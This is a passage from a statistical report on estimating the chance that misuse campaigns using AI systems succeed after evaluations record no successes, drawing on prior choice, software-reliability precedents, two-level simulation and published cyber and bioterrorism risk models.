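Doubt about the tail changes the estimated campaign success probability more than sampling error does for most campaigns that are much longer than the test, but not for campaigns that are much shorter. Sampling error is the variation in results that repeating the same n attempts would produce. An evaluator who distrusts a record of 50 failures may want to repeat the test or make it longer, which would help if sampling error were the main problem, but the evaluator is also unsure about the tail.

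### What repeating the test would show

If p = 10^-4, all 50 attempts fail 99.5% of the time. If 200 evaluators each ran the test, about 199 would see no successes and one would see a single success. They could infer little about p from their agreement, because they would also agree if p were 10^-8, even though a long campaign would then be far less likely to succeed.

If p = 10^-4, the choice of prior changes the campaign estimate more than luck in the test typically does. With the Beta(0.05, 1) prior, the estimate is 23% after 50 failures and 99.6% after one success in 50 attempts, and its standard deviation across repeated tests is about 5 percentage points. With the uniform prior, the standard deviation is only 0.04 points. After the same 50 failures, the two priors give estimates 76 points apart.

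Sampling error is much larger if p is near 1/n. At p = 1.4%, half of all 50-attempt tests would produce a success, and an evaluator with the Beta(0.05, 1) prior would report almost 100% after those tests and 23% after the rest. Fifty failures alone can't rule out a p this high. Under that prior, though, the chance that p is above 1% after 50 failures is only about 3%, so the possibility of an unlucky test accounts for about 3 of the 23 percentage points.

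### Splitting the uncertainty

After the test, the evaluator has to predict the campaign's outcome from one fixed record. The evaluator doesn't know which tail is right, what p is under a given tail, or, even if p were known, whether the campaign will succeed.

The law of total variance separates them. It says that the variance of any quantity is its average variance once we know some other fact, plus the variance of its average as that fact changes. Let Y be 1 if the campaign succeeds and 0 if it fails, let q = 1 − (1 − p)^B be its chance of success at a given p, and let T be the tail. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q). Applying the law once for p and once for T gives

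Var(Y) = E[q(1 − q)] + E[Var(q | T)] + Var(E[q | T]),

where E is an average over the evaluator's beliefs. The three terms correspond, in order, to the three uncertainties above.

In the running example, the uniform, Jeffreys and Beta(0.05, 1) priors serve as three candidate tails, with tail exponents a of 1, 0.5 and 0.05. The result depends on whether the evaluator finds them equally plausible before or after seeing the 50 failures.

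| Share of the variance | Equally plausible after the test | Equally plausible before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with p known | 8% | 12% |
| Uncertainty about p under a given tail | 33% | 65% |
| Uncertainty about which tail is right | 59% | 23% |
| *Campaign success probability* | *72%* | *31%* |

Chance is a small part of the total in both columns, but doubt about which tail is right is the largest part only in the first. In the second column, Bayes' rule puts 89% of the weight on Beta(0.05, 1), under which 50 failures were 41 times as likely as under the uniform prior. That ratio is large because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on high success rates, which 50 failures make unlikely, and not because of the tail itself.

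*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds a similar mix of errors in forecasts based on a continuous risk score instead of a count of successes. It repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. Random noise typically makes the forecast of the worst scores too high, curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and a rare kind of input missing from the small set makes it too low. More inputs of the kinds already in the small set would reduce the noise but not reveal the missing kind.

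### Ten times as many attempts

Suppose the evaluator makes 500 attempts instead of 50, with the same effort per attempt, and all of them fail. By the approximation 1 − (n/(n + B))^a from the discussion of priors, the campaign success probability for 10,000 further attempts changes as follows:

| Tail exponent (a) | After 50 failures | After 500 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 78% |
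| 0.05 | 23% | 14% |

Increasing the number of failures from 50 to 500 lowers the estimate by 4 to 15 percentage points. Changing a from 1 to 0.05 lowers it by 76 points after 50 failures and by 81 points after 500, so the extra failures slightly widen the gap between the two estimates.

This comparison depends on how far apart the candidate tails are, and 1 and 0.05 are far apart. There is a fairer way to compare the two effects. The approximation depends only on the product a × ln(1 + B/n), so making the test ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying a by

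ln(1 + B/(10n)) / ln(1 + B/n).

In the running example this is 0.57. So if the evaluator can't determine a to within a factor of about 1.7, doubt about the tail matters more than a tenfold larger test. The exponent of about 0.35 that Levi fitted to maths and coding benchmarks already differs by almost that factor from the 0.21 in the example with 40 unsolved tasks.

More data also can't correct a formula of the wrong shape. Kazdan and colleagues show that as the number of attempts per task grows without limit, their fitted beta distribution converges to the best available beta. Its predicted pass@k may still differ from the true value, because the real distribution of success probabilities may not be a beta.

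So far this supports the claim, but it assumes that the extra attempts all fail, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. The chance of at least one success in the 450 extra attempts is 90% for a = 1, 68% for a = 0.5 and 11% for a = 0.05, so the larger test can help tell these tails apart. If an evaluator finds the three tails equally plausible after 50 failures and the next 450 attempts also fail, the weight on a = 0.05 rises from 33% to 68% and the campaign estimate falls from 72% to 36%.

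Extending the test from 50 to 500 attempts is useful under the first two priors because they put a lot of weight on values of p between 1/500 and 1/50, which 500 attempts can detect and 50 often can't. But for an evaluator who is evenly split between p = 10^-4 and p = 10^-8, 450 more failures lower the campaign estimate only from 31.6% to 30.9%. More attempts reduce doubt about the success rates that the longer test can detect, but barely reduce doubt about lower rates.

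### When more attempts help

The ratio of the campaign's length to the test's, B/n, determines how much a longer test can lower the estimate. The last column of the table shows the factor by which a would have to shrink to lower the estimate as much as a test ten times as long would.

| B/n | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.05 | Equivalent reduction in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10 times |
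| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 0.5% | 9.6 times |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 3.4% | 7.3 times |
| 10 | 91% | 70% | 11% | 3.5 times |
| 200 (running example) | 99.5% | 93% | 23% | 1.7 times |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 1.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 1.2 times |

When the campaign is much shorter than the test, its chance of success is close to aB/n, so making the test ten times larger cuts the risk about tenfold, whatever a is. When the campaign is much longer than the test, even a small error in a can matter more than a tenfold increase in test size.

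In the running example, lowering the estimate to 1% would take about 990,000 failures for a = 1, 490,000 for a = 0.5 and 45,000 for a = 0.05. All three figures are more than the number of attempts in the campaign. The rule of three, which doesn't use a prior, required 3 million.

Li and colleagues study a problem where B is 1. They ask when a developer can stop testing because the next session is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. They prove that the probability of a new kind of failure falls to zero as testing continues, provided that the possible outputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can. Their method therefore stops eventually. But they point out that no useful bound can be fixed before seeing the data, because a sufficiently heavy tail of unseen failures could keep the probability near 1.

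A single success in the 50 attempts would make success in a long campaign almost certain under all three tails. The campaign estimates would be 99.998%, 99.97% and 99.6%, instead of 99.5%, 93% and 23%. A calculation without a prior leads to nearly the same conclusion, because one success in 50 attempts gives a 95% lower bound on p of about 0.1%, and at that rate 10,000 attempts almost always include a success. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes the same effect in engineering, where even a few observed failures make conclusions much less sensitive to the prior. The success has to be genuine, because a false alarm would raise the estimates just as much.

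A longer test is therefore useful mainly because it might produce a success. If the evaluator is already fairly sure that p is far below 1/n, a success is unlikely.

### The same argument about software

Engineers reached this conclusion in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over control of aircraft and industrial plants. They wanted to show that software would almost never fail, and their evidence was a long test with no failures.

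Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of flight. For a program that has run for t_0 hours without failing, they give the probability that it runs for another t hours as

((b + t_0)/(b + t_0 + t))^a,

where a and b describe the assessor's prior. When b is small compared with t_0, this is the formula (n/(n + B))^a with hours in place of attempts. For an assessor who brings no real prior knowledge, they set a = 1 and b = 0. The program then has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, so an assessor who wants an even chance of 10^9 hours without a failure needs to see 10^9 hours without one.

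In their worked example, an assessor needs an even chance that the program will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. With a prior of a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, passing the test is just enough to bring the chance to 50%. But the prior alone already gave 45.8%, so the test added only about 4 percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini also had evidence that real software has a long tail of rare faults. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. In another project, engineers removed faults as they found them. Almost 12 times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold, because the engineers had removed the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini attributed the problem to a shortage of evidence rather than to the models, and did not expect better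 statistics to solve it.

The same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so the wait would average more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still leave the rate very uncertain. In the 1991 conference version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they considered a test designed to reject good systems only 5% of the time. If the test stopped at the first failure, it had a more than 50% chance of accepting a system ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures cut that chance to about 2%.

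The strongest example involves a mistaken assumption of independence. Suppose engineers run three separately written versions of a program and let them vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the system fails at a rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If the versions sometimes share a mistake, the true rate might be 10^-7 per hour, more than 300 times higher. Even at that rate, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers could easily take that result as support for independence.

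Independence failed where researchers could check it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model that assumes independence but can never confirm it for extremely rare failures. A model that predicts common failures well, even the best one available, may predict rare failures poorly, and a different model may predict them better.

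Their argument has an exception when a system can be tested on far more inputs than it will receive in use. For example, a system that receives one input a month and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second would need only about 16 days of testing. An AI evaluation would have the same advantage if the evaluator could easily make many attempts and attackers could make only a few.

### When the argument itself is wrong

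The variance split covers only the tails the evaluator thought to include. An estimate can also be wrong because of a mistaken theory or an arithmetic error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that for very unlikely catastrophes, the chance of such an error can contribute more to the risk than the calculated probability does.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability if the argument is sound. The probability that people need is

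P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flaws are at least this common. One study of medical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny of the best ones, and serious errors don't always lead to retraction. Physical models can also fail badly. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

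Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. A report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York relied on an analysis that put the risk of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 × 10^-9 per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 10^-12 per year. An argument can therefore be flawed while its conclusion is right, which is why the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

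*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the idea to the Large Hadron Collider. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong, and concludes that this chance mostly determines the upper bound on the risk. The bound is valid but very high, because it assumes that a flawed assessment would make disaster certain.

To apply the formula to the running example, suppose the evaluator's extrapolation method puts p at 10^-8, which gives the campaign a 0.01% chance of success, and that the method has been right in all five cases where someone could check it. Littlewood and Strigini use Laplace's rule of succession to assess development methods with a good track record. Here the rule gives a 1 in 7 chance that the extrapolation method is wrong this time, in which case the evaluator falls back on the 23% from Beta(0.05, 1). Averaged over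 both cases, the campaign success probability is 3.3%, over 300 times the method's own figure. Even after 98 correct predictions out of 98, it would be 0.24%. More failed attempts at the dangerous task would do little to reduce this doubt, but a second argument that didn't share the first one's assumptions could reduce it a lot.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so a flaw in the estimate is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate that is close to 1. An evaluator who starts with the uniform prior's 99.5% and gives Beta(0.05, 1) a 10% chance of being right should lower the estimate to about 92%.

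They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

Britain's nuclear regulator dealt with the same difficulty through guidelines that, according to Littlewood and Strigini, did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety systems.

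### Objections to the claim

As with the cracked welds, what counts as chance and what counts as ignorance depends on the analyst's model, so the variance shares are not facts about the AI system. If each campaign attacks a different target and p varies between targets, an analyst could treat the uncertainty about p under a given tail as chance. The share due to chance in the first column of the variance table would then rise from 8% to 41%. But the campaign success probability would still be 72%, and doubt about which tail is right would still account for 59% of the variance.

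Sometimes a system's design limits the choice of model. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a case where an assessor can't know the chance of a dangerous failure but can work out its mathematical form from the system's architecture, and then needs only simple arithmetic to assess it. There is no such formula for an AI agent working on an open-ended task. In the example of the forty milestone failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could support a budget of 185 single-step attempts or only 10, depending on what they assumed a failure erased.

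A more serious objection is that good evidence about the tail can reduce this doubt. In the earlier example where results on other tasks put a between 0.15 and 0.3, the campaign estimate varied by only 25 percentage points. With a fixed at 0.21, going from 50 failures to 500 lowers the estimate from 67% to 47%, or 20 points. In this example, doubt about the tail matters about as much as a tenfold larger test, and with slightly better evidence about a, the larger test would matter more.

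This objection is correct if the dangerous task belongs with the others. Littlewood and Strigini examined the same kind of evidence for software and found no convincing measure of how similar two products were. They asked, for example, whether building an automatic landing system was similar to building electronic flight controls. An evaluator must likewise judge how similar a benchmark is to a real attack, and in the earlier example the estimate ranged from 3% to 53% depending on that judgment alone.

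The risk is low under any of these tails if attackers can make few enough attempts. If they can make only five after the evaluator's 50 failures, the estimates are about 9%, 5% and 0.5%. If the evaluator has a million failures and the attackers have 10,000 attempts, the estimates are 1% or less, and the 95% upper bound, which needs no prior, is 3%. Chance then accounts for about 99% of the variance, even though the highest estimate is 20 times the lowest. Whether a 20-fold difference between small probabilities matters depends on the harm. Ord and colleagues note that an additional one-in-a-million chance deserves further study if the harm is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

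## Putting the estimate into a misuse risk model

A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know more than how often an attack would work. It also has to ask how many people would try, how often they would try, and how much damage a success would do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these factors for misuse risks as

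expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success.

The success probability p is the third factor. We take the number of attempts as given here, so the product of the first two factors is the attempt budget B, and the expected number of successes is Bp.

If every success does separate damage of about the same size, as in fraud, the expected harm is proportional to p, so the mean of p is enough to calculate it, however uncertain p is. But in a catastrophe, one success may do most of the harm. The expected harm then depends mainly on the chance of at least one success, which is not proportional to p.

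### Average the outcomes, not the success rates

Suppose that after 50 failures the evaluator gives a 10% probability to p = 10^-3 and a 90% probability to p = 10^-8. Attackers will make 10,000 attempts. There are three tempting ways to calculate the campaign success probability:

| Method | Campaign success probability |
|---|---|
| Put the mean p (10^-4) into the formula | 63% |
| Put the most likely p (10^-8) into the formula | 0.01% |
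| Use the formula for each p, then average the results | 10% |

As in the earlier example with four values of p, only the last is correct. There is a 10% chance that p is 10^-3, in which case the campaign almost certainly succeeds. If p is 10^-8, it almost certainly fails.

The mean p gives the right expected number of successes, which is 1. But there would be about ten successes if p is 10^-3 and practically none otherwise. Ten successes count ten times towards the expected number but only once towards the chance of at least one. Putting the mean into the formula therefore overstates that chance, because it treats p as if it were known to be 10^-4.

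Using the mean p can overstate the campaign success probability but never understate it. As p rises, that probability climbs steeply and then flattens as it approaches 1. For a curve of this shape, the average of its values is never higher than its value at the average p (a case of Jensen's inequality). Using the most likely p can understate the probability, and here it gives an answer a thousand times too low.

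For short campaigns the mean p works well:

| Attempt budget (B) | Using the mean p | Averaging the results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.1% |

The condition is that pB is small for every plausible p, not just for the mean. If pB is never above 0.1, using the mean p overstates the answer by at most about 5% of its value. At 10,000 attempts, the evaluator would have to rule out every p above 10^-5, which 50 failures can't do.

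### One unknown shared by every attacker

In the earlier example, ten groups each make 10,000 attempts with the same AI system. If they use similar set-ups and attack similar targets, they share the same p, so if it is 10^-3 for one group, it is 10^-3 for all of them. A simulation that draws a fresh p for each group wrongly treats these values as independent.

| Outcome | One p shared by all groups | A fresh p for each group |
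|---|---|---|
| At least one group succeeds | 10% | 65% |
| At least five succeed | 10% | 0.16% |
| All ten succeed | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average number of successful groups | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The averages agree, so someone who checks only the expected harm won't notice the mistake. But the simulation with fresh draws greatly overstates the chance of a single success and puts the chance of many successes near zero. For a government planning its emergency response, the 10% chance that all ten groups succeed may be the most important number in the table.

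Drawing a new p for every attempt is even worse. Each attempt then succeeds independently with the mean probability, which gives the same incorrect 63% for a single campaign.

### Two loops

Risk analysts avoid this with a two-level simulation, also called two-dimensional Monte Carlo. As the manual for Oracle's simulation software describes it, an outer loop draws values for the uncertain quantities and then freezes them while an inner loop runs the whole model. For the ten groups, the steps are:

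1. Draw p from the posterior, here 10^-3 with probability 10% and 10^-8 otherwise.
2. Keep that p for all ten groups, simulate their attempts, and count the groups that succeed.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with the same p, and record how often each number of groups succeeds.
4. Go back to step 1 and draw p again.

Each pass through the outer loop gives one possible estimate of how dangerous the system is. In about a tenth of the passes, at least one group is almost certain to succeed, and in the rest the chance that any group succeeds is about 0.1%. Results vary between passes because p is unknown, and within a pass because of chance.

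For this simple model, we could replace the inner loop with the campaign formula. The loop is useful when groups stop after a success, learn from one another or face defenders who react. If the evaluator wants only the overall probability of each outcome, one inner run per draw is enough, as long as every group in that run shares the same p.

Extra inner runs can't make up for too few outer draws. If the dangerous case had a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, a simulation with 1,000 outer draws would miss it completely 37% of the time.

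Other shared unknowns belong in the outer loop. If the evaluator is unsure which tail is right, the simulation should draw the tail first and then p. Access to the model's dangerous capabilities is also partly a shared unknown, because a method of bypassing safeguards can spread quickly from one group to all the others. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) splits an attacker's chance of completing a step into the chance of getting this access and the chance of success given access. Its experts estimated only the second. Differences in skill or luck between groups belong in the inner loop.

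The outcomes can support statements that sound contradictory. Suppose each successful group does $1 billion of damage. The evaluator could correctly report 90% confidence that the expected damage is about $1 million, that the expected damage is $1 billion, or that there is a 10% chance damage exceeds $5 billion. The first report treats p as an unknown fact and gives the expected damage in the more likely case, while the other two average over both the more likely and less likely cases.

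### How published models fill in the missing probabilities

The two-value example assumes that someone can supply the probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to estimate them for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Like the milestone method, their models multiply the success probabilities of an attack's steps.

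The researchers took the probabilities without AI from incident data and expert review. No such data existed for attackers using AI, so they asked experts to infer the probabilities from benchmarks. The experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step using an AI system if a given hacking task were the hardest one the system could reliably solve. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers then fitted beta distributions to the probability estimates.

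Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one model, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different experts. For the ransomware model, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' step probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increases in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold despite the similar values of p.

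The simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves links between an expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 10 attackers with a 1% chance each. Their forecasts average about 5 successes. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average probability would give only about 3.

The human experts' total for the ransomware model was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulations gave a lower risk than the mean. A reader who took a typical simulation as the answer would therefore have understated the expected harm.

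Benchmark mapping lets the models cover abilities that no AI has yet shown. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from a system that could solve every task in their two benchmarks, at a time when the best model solved 55% of one of them, Cybench. The best Cybench score has since reached about 93% (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to an attacker's success, so nobody can yet check the mapping. They also say that attacks that don't happen today need a different approach, because their models multiply a baseline number of attackers, which is zero for those attacks.

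Anterola and colleagues use results from The Last Ones, the simulated company network, as success probabilities for attacks on large companies. They assume that AI adds 7,500 such attacks a year and that each success costs $4 million, so the added harm per year is $30 billion times p, the success probability. For a model with no successes in 10 runs, they list p as "below 0.05" in their table of results but count no harm from these attacks in the total.

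Ten failures don't support either figure. A 95% upper bound below 5% would take 59 failures. The table below applies their formula to other ways of reading the same ten failures and compares the results with those for the two models that succeeded.

| Source of the success probability | p | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10, treated as zero | 0 | $0 |
| 0 of 10, mean with the Beta(0.05, 1) prior | 0.45% | $0.14 billion |
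| 0 of 10, mean with the uniform prior | 8.3% | $2.5 billion |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's system card) | 20% | $6 billion |
| 0 of 10, 95% upper bound | 26% | $7.8 billion |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 60% | $18 billion |

Using the upper bound as an estimate would make a model that never succeeded appear more dangerous than one that succeeded twice. The two means are better inputs, and they need no further averaging because this formula is proportional to p. The resulting estimates still differ 18-fold because of the prior, and fall on opposite sides of the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point.

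The choice has little effect on their total, which is $49.9 billion if these attacks contribute nothing and $67.9 billion at the level of Mythos Preview. Nearly $50 billion of either figure comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. They describe all these inputs as illustrative and draw a firm conclusion only about public access, where the total stays above $1 billion across the full range of their baseline.

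A total made up mostly of common crimes can hide the risk from catastrophic attacks. Anterola and colleagues chose success probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01 by judgement for the most sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. These attacks add only $0.25 billion to the total, but they alone would pass the $1 billion mark if the probabilities were about four times as high.

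The paper also estimates the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% observed for Mythos Preview, and the researchers do not resolve the discrepancy. The step probabilities came from the SaferAI ransomware model, which describes a different kind of attack.

Data on biological attacks are even scarcer. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models the chance that a single attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. The model has six factors, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would spread. For steps without precedent, Righetti combined case studies, comparable events in other fields, forecasts and interviews.

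In the report's next scenario, a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI can also help plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%.

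If none of 50 graduates using AI succeeded in such a trial, the upper bound on their success rate would still be almost six times the 1% that Righetti assumes for graduates without AI.

The report's central estimate of expected deaths in the AI scenario is 14,000 a year, the median over its simulations, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the simulated values were roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with that median and the same ratio between the top and bottom of the range, their mean would be about 58,000. Someone weighing the expected deaths against the cost of safeguards would need the mean.

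### What to give the decision-maker

Suppose a company can release a system now or spend $50 million on safeguards that would remove the risk. A successful campaign would do $1 billion of damage. If the company compares expected costs, it should buy the safeguards whenever the probability of a successful campaign is above 5%.

The strongest argument for reporting a mean is that this comparison requires one. In the two-value example, the campaign success probability is 10%, so the expected damage is $100 million and the safeguards are worth buying. Using the most likely p instead would give an expected damage of $100,000. As in the earlier case for candour, the evaluator reports an honest average and leaves any extra caution to the decision-maker.

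To decide whether more testing is worthwhile, the company needs the full distribution of campaign success probabilities, not just the mean. The campaign would also have a 10% chance of success if the company knew that p was about 10^-5, but then it would learn nothing from further tests. In the two-value example, another 3,000 attempts would produce a success 95% of the time if p were 10^-3. A perfect test would cut the expected cost from $50 million to about $5 million, because the company would buy the safeguards only in the dangerous case.

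A distribution can also make the evaluator seem to know more than they do. After 50 failures, a smooth curve running down to p = 10^-12 reflects the prior almost entirely, but readers can't tell that from looking at it. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. An evaluator can calculate this probability from a two-level simulation, and it is easier to use than a curve, but it depends just as much on the prior.

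An upper bound needs no prior, and anyone with the test results can check it. It is enough for a decision when the test has many more attempts than the campaign. In the earlier case, with a million failures in testing and 10,000 attempts by attackers, the bound is 3%, which is below the company's 5% limit. After only 50 failures, the bound doesn't help the company choose between its two options.

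Finally, the evaluator can report the estimate under several tails. In the running example, the three priors compared earlier all give more than 5%, so the company should buy the safeguards whichever prior is right. If attackers could make only five attempts, some estimates would be above 5% and others below, and the company would have to decide which tail was most credible. The range of estimates has no confidence level, and adding another tail can widen it, so the evaluator should justify each tail included.

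These summaries answer different questions, and an evaluator can easily provide the mean, the bound and the range together. Anterola and colleagues also recommend fixing the number of runs, the token budget and the software around the model in advance, and reporting an interval instead of a single rate. A usable report of a record with no successes states:

- how many independent attempts the evaluator made, what counted as one (a detail developers often omit), and which attempts shared a set-up;
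- whether the evaluator fixed that number in advance, and which runs the analysis leaves out;
- the model version, tools, token and time limits, and whether safeguards were active;
- the task, and the reasons for thinking that it resembles the real attack;
- what counted as success, and how often the scoring misses a real one or reports a false one;
- the upper bound on p, with its confidence level;
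- the attempt budget assumed for the forecast, and whether attackers could learn between attempts;
- the prior and the evidence for it, the campaign success probability averaged over p, and the result under other plausible tails.
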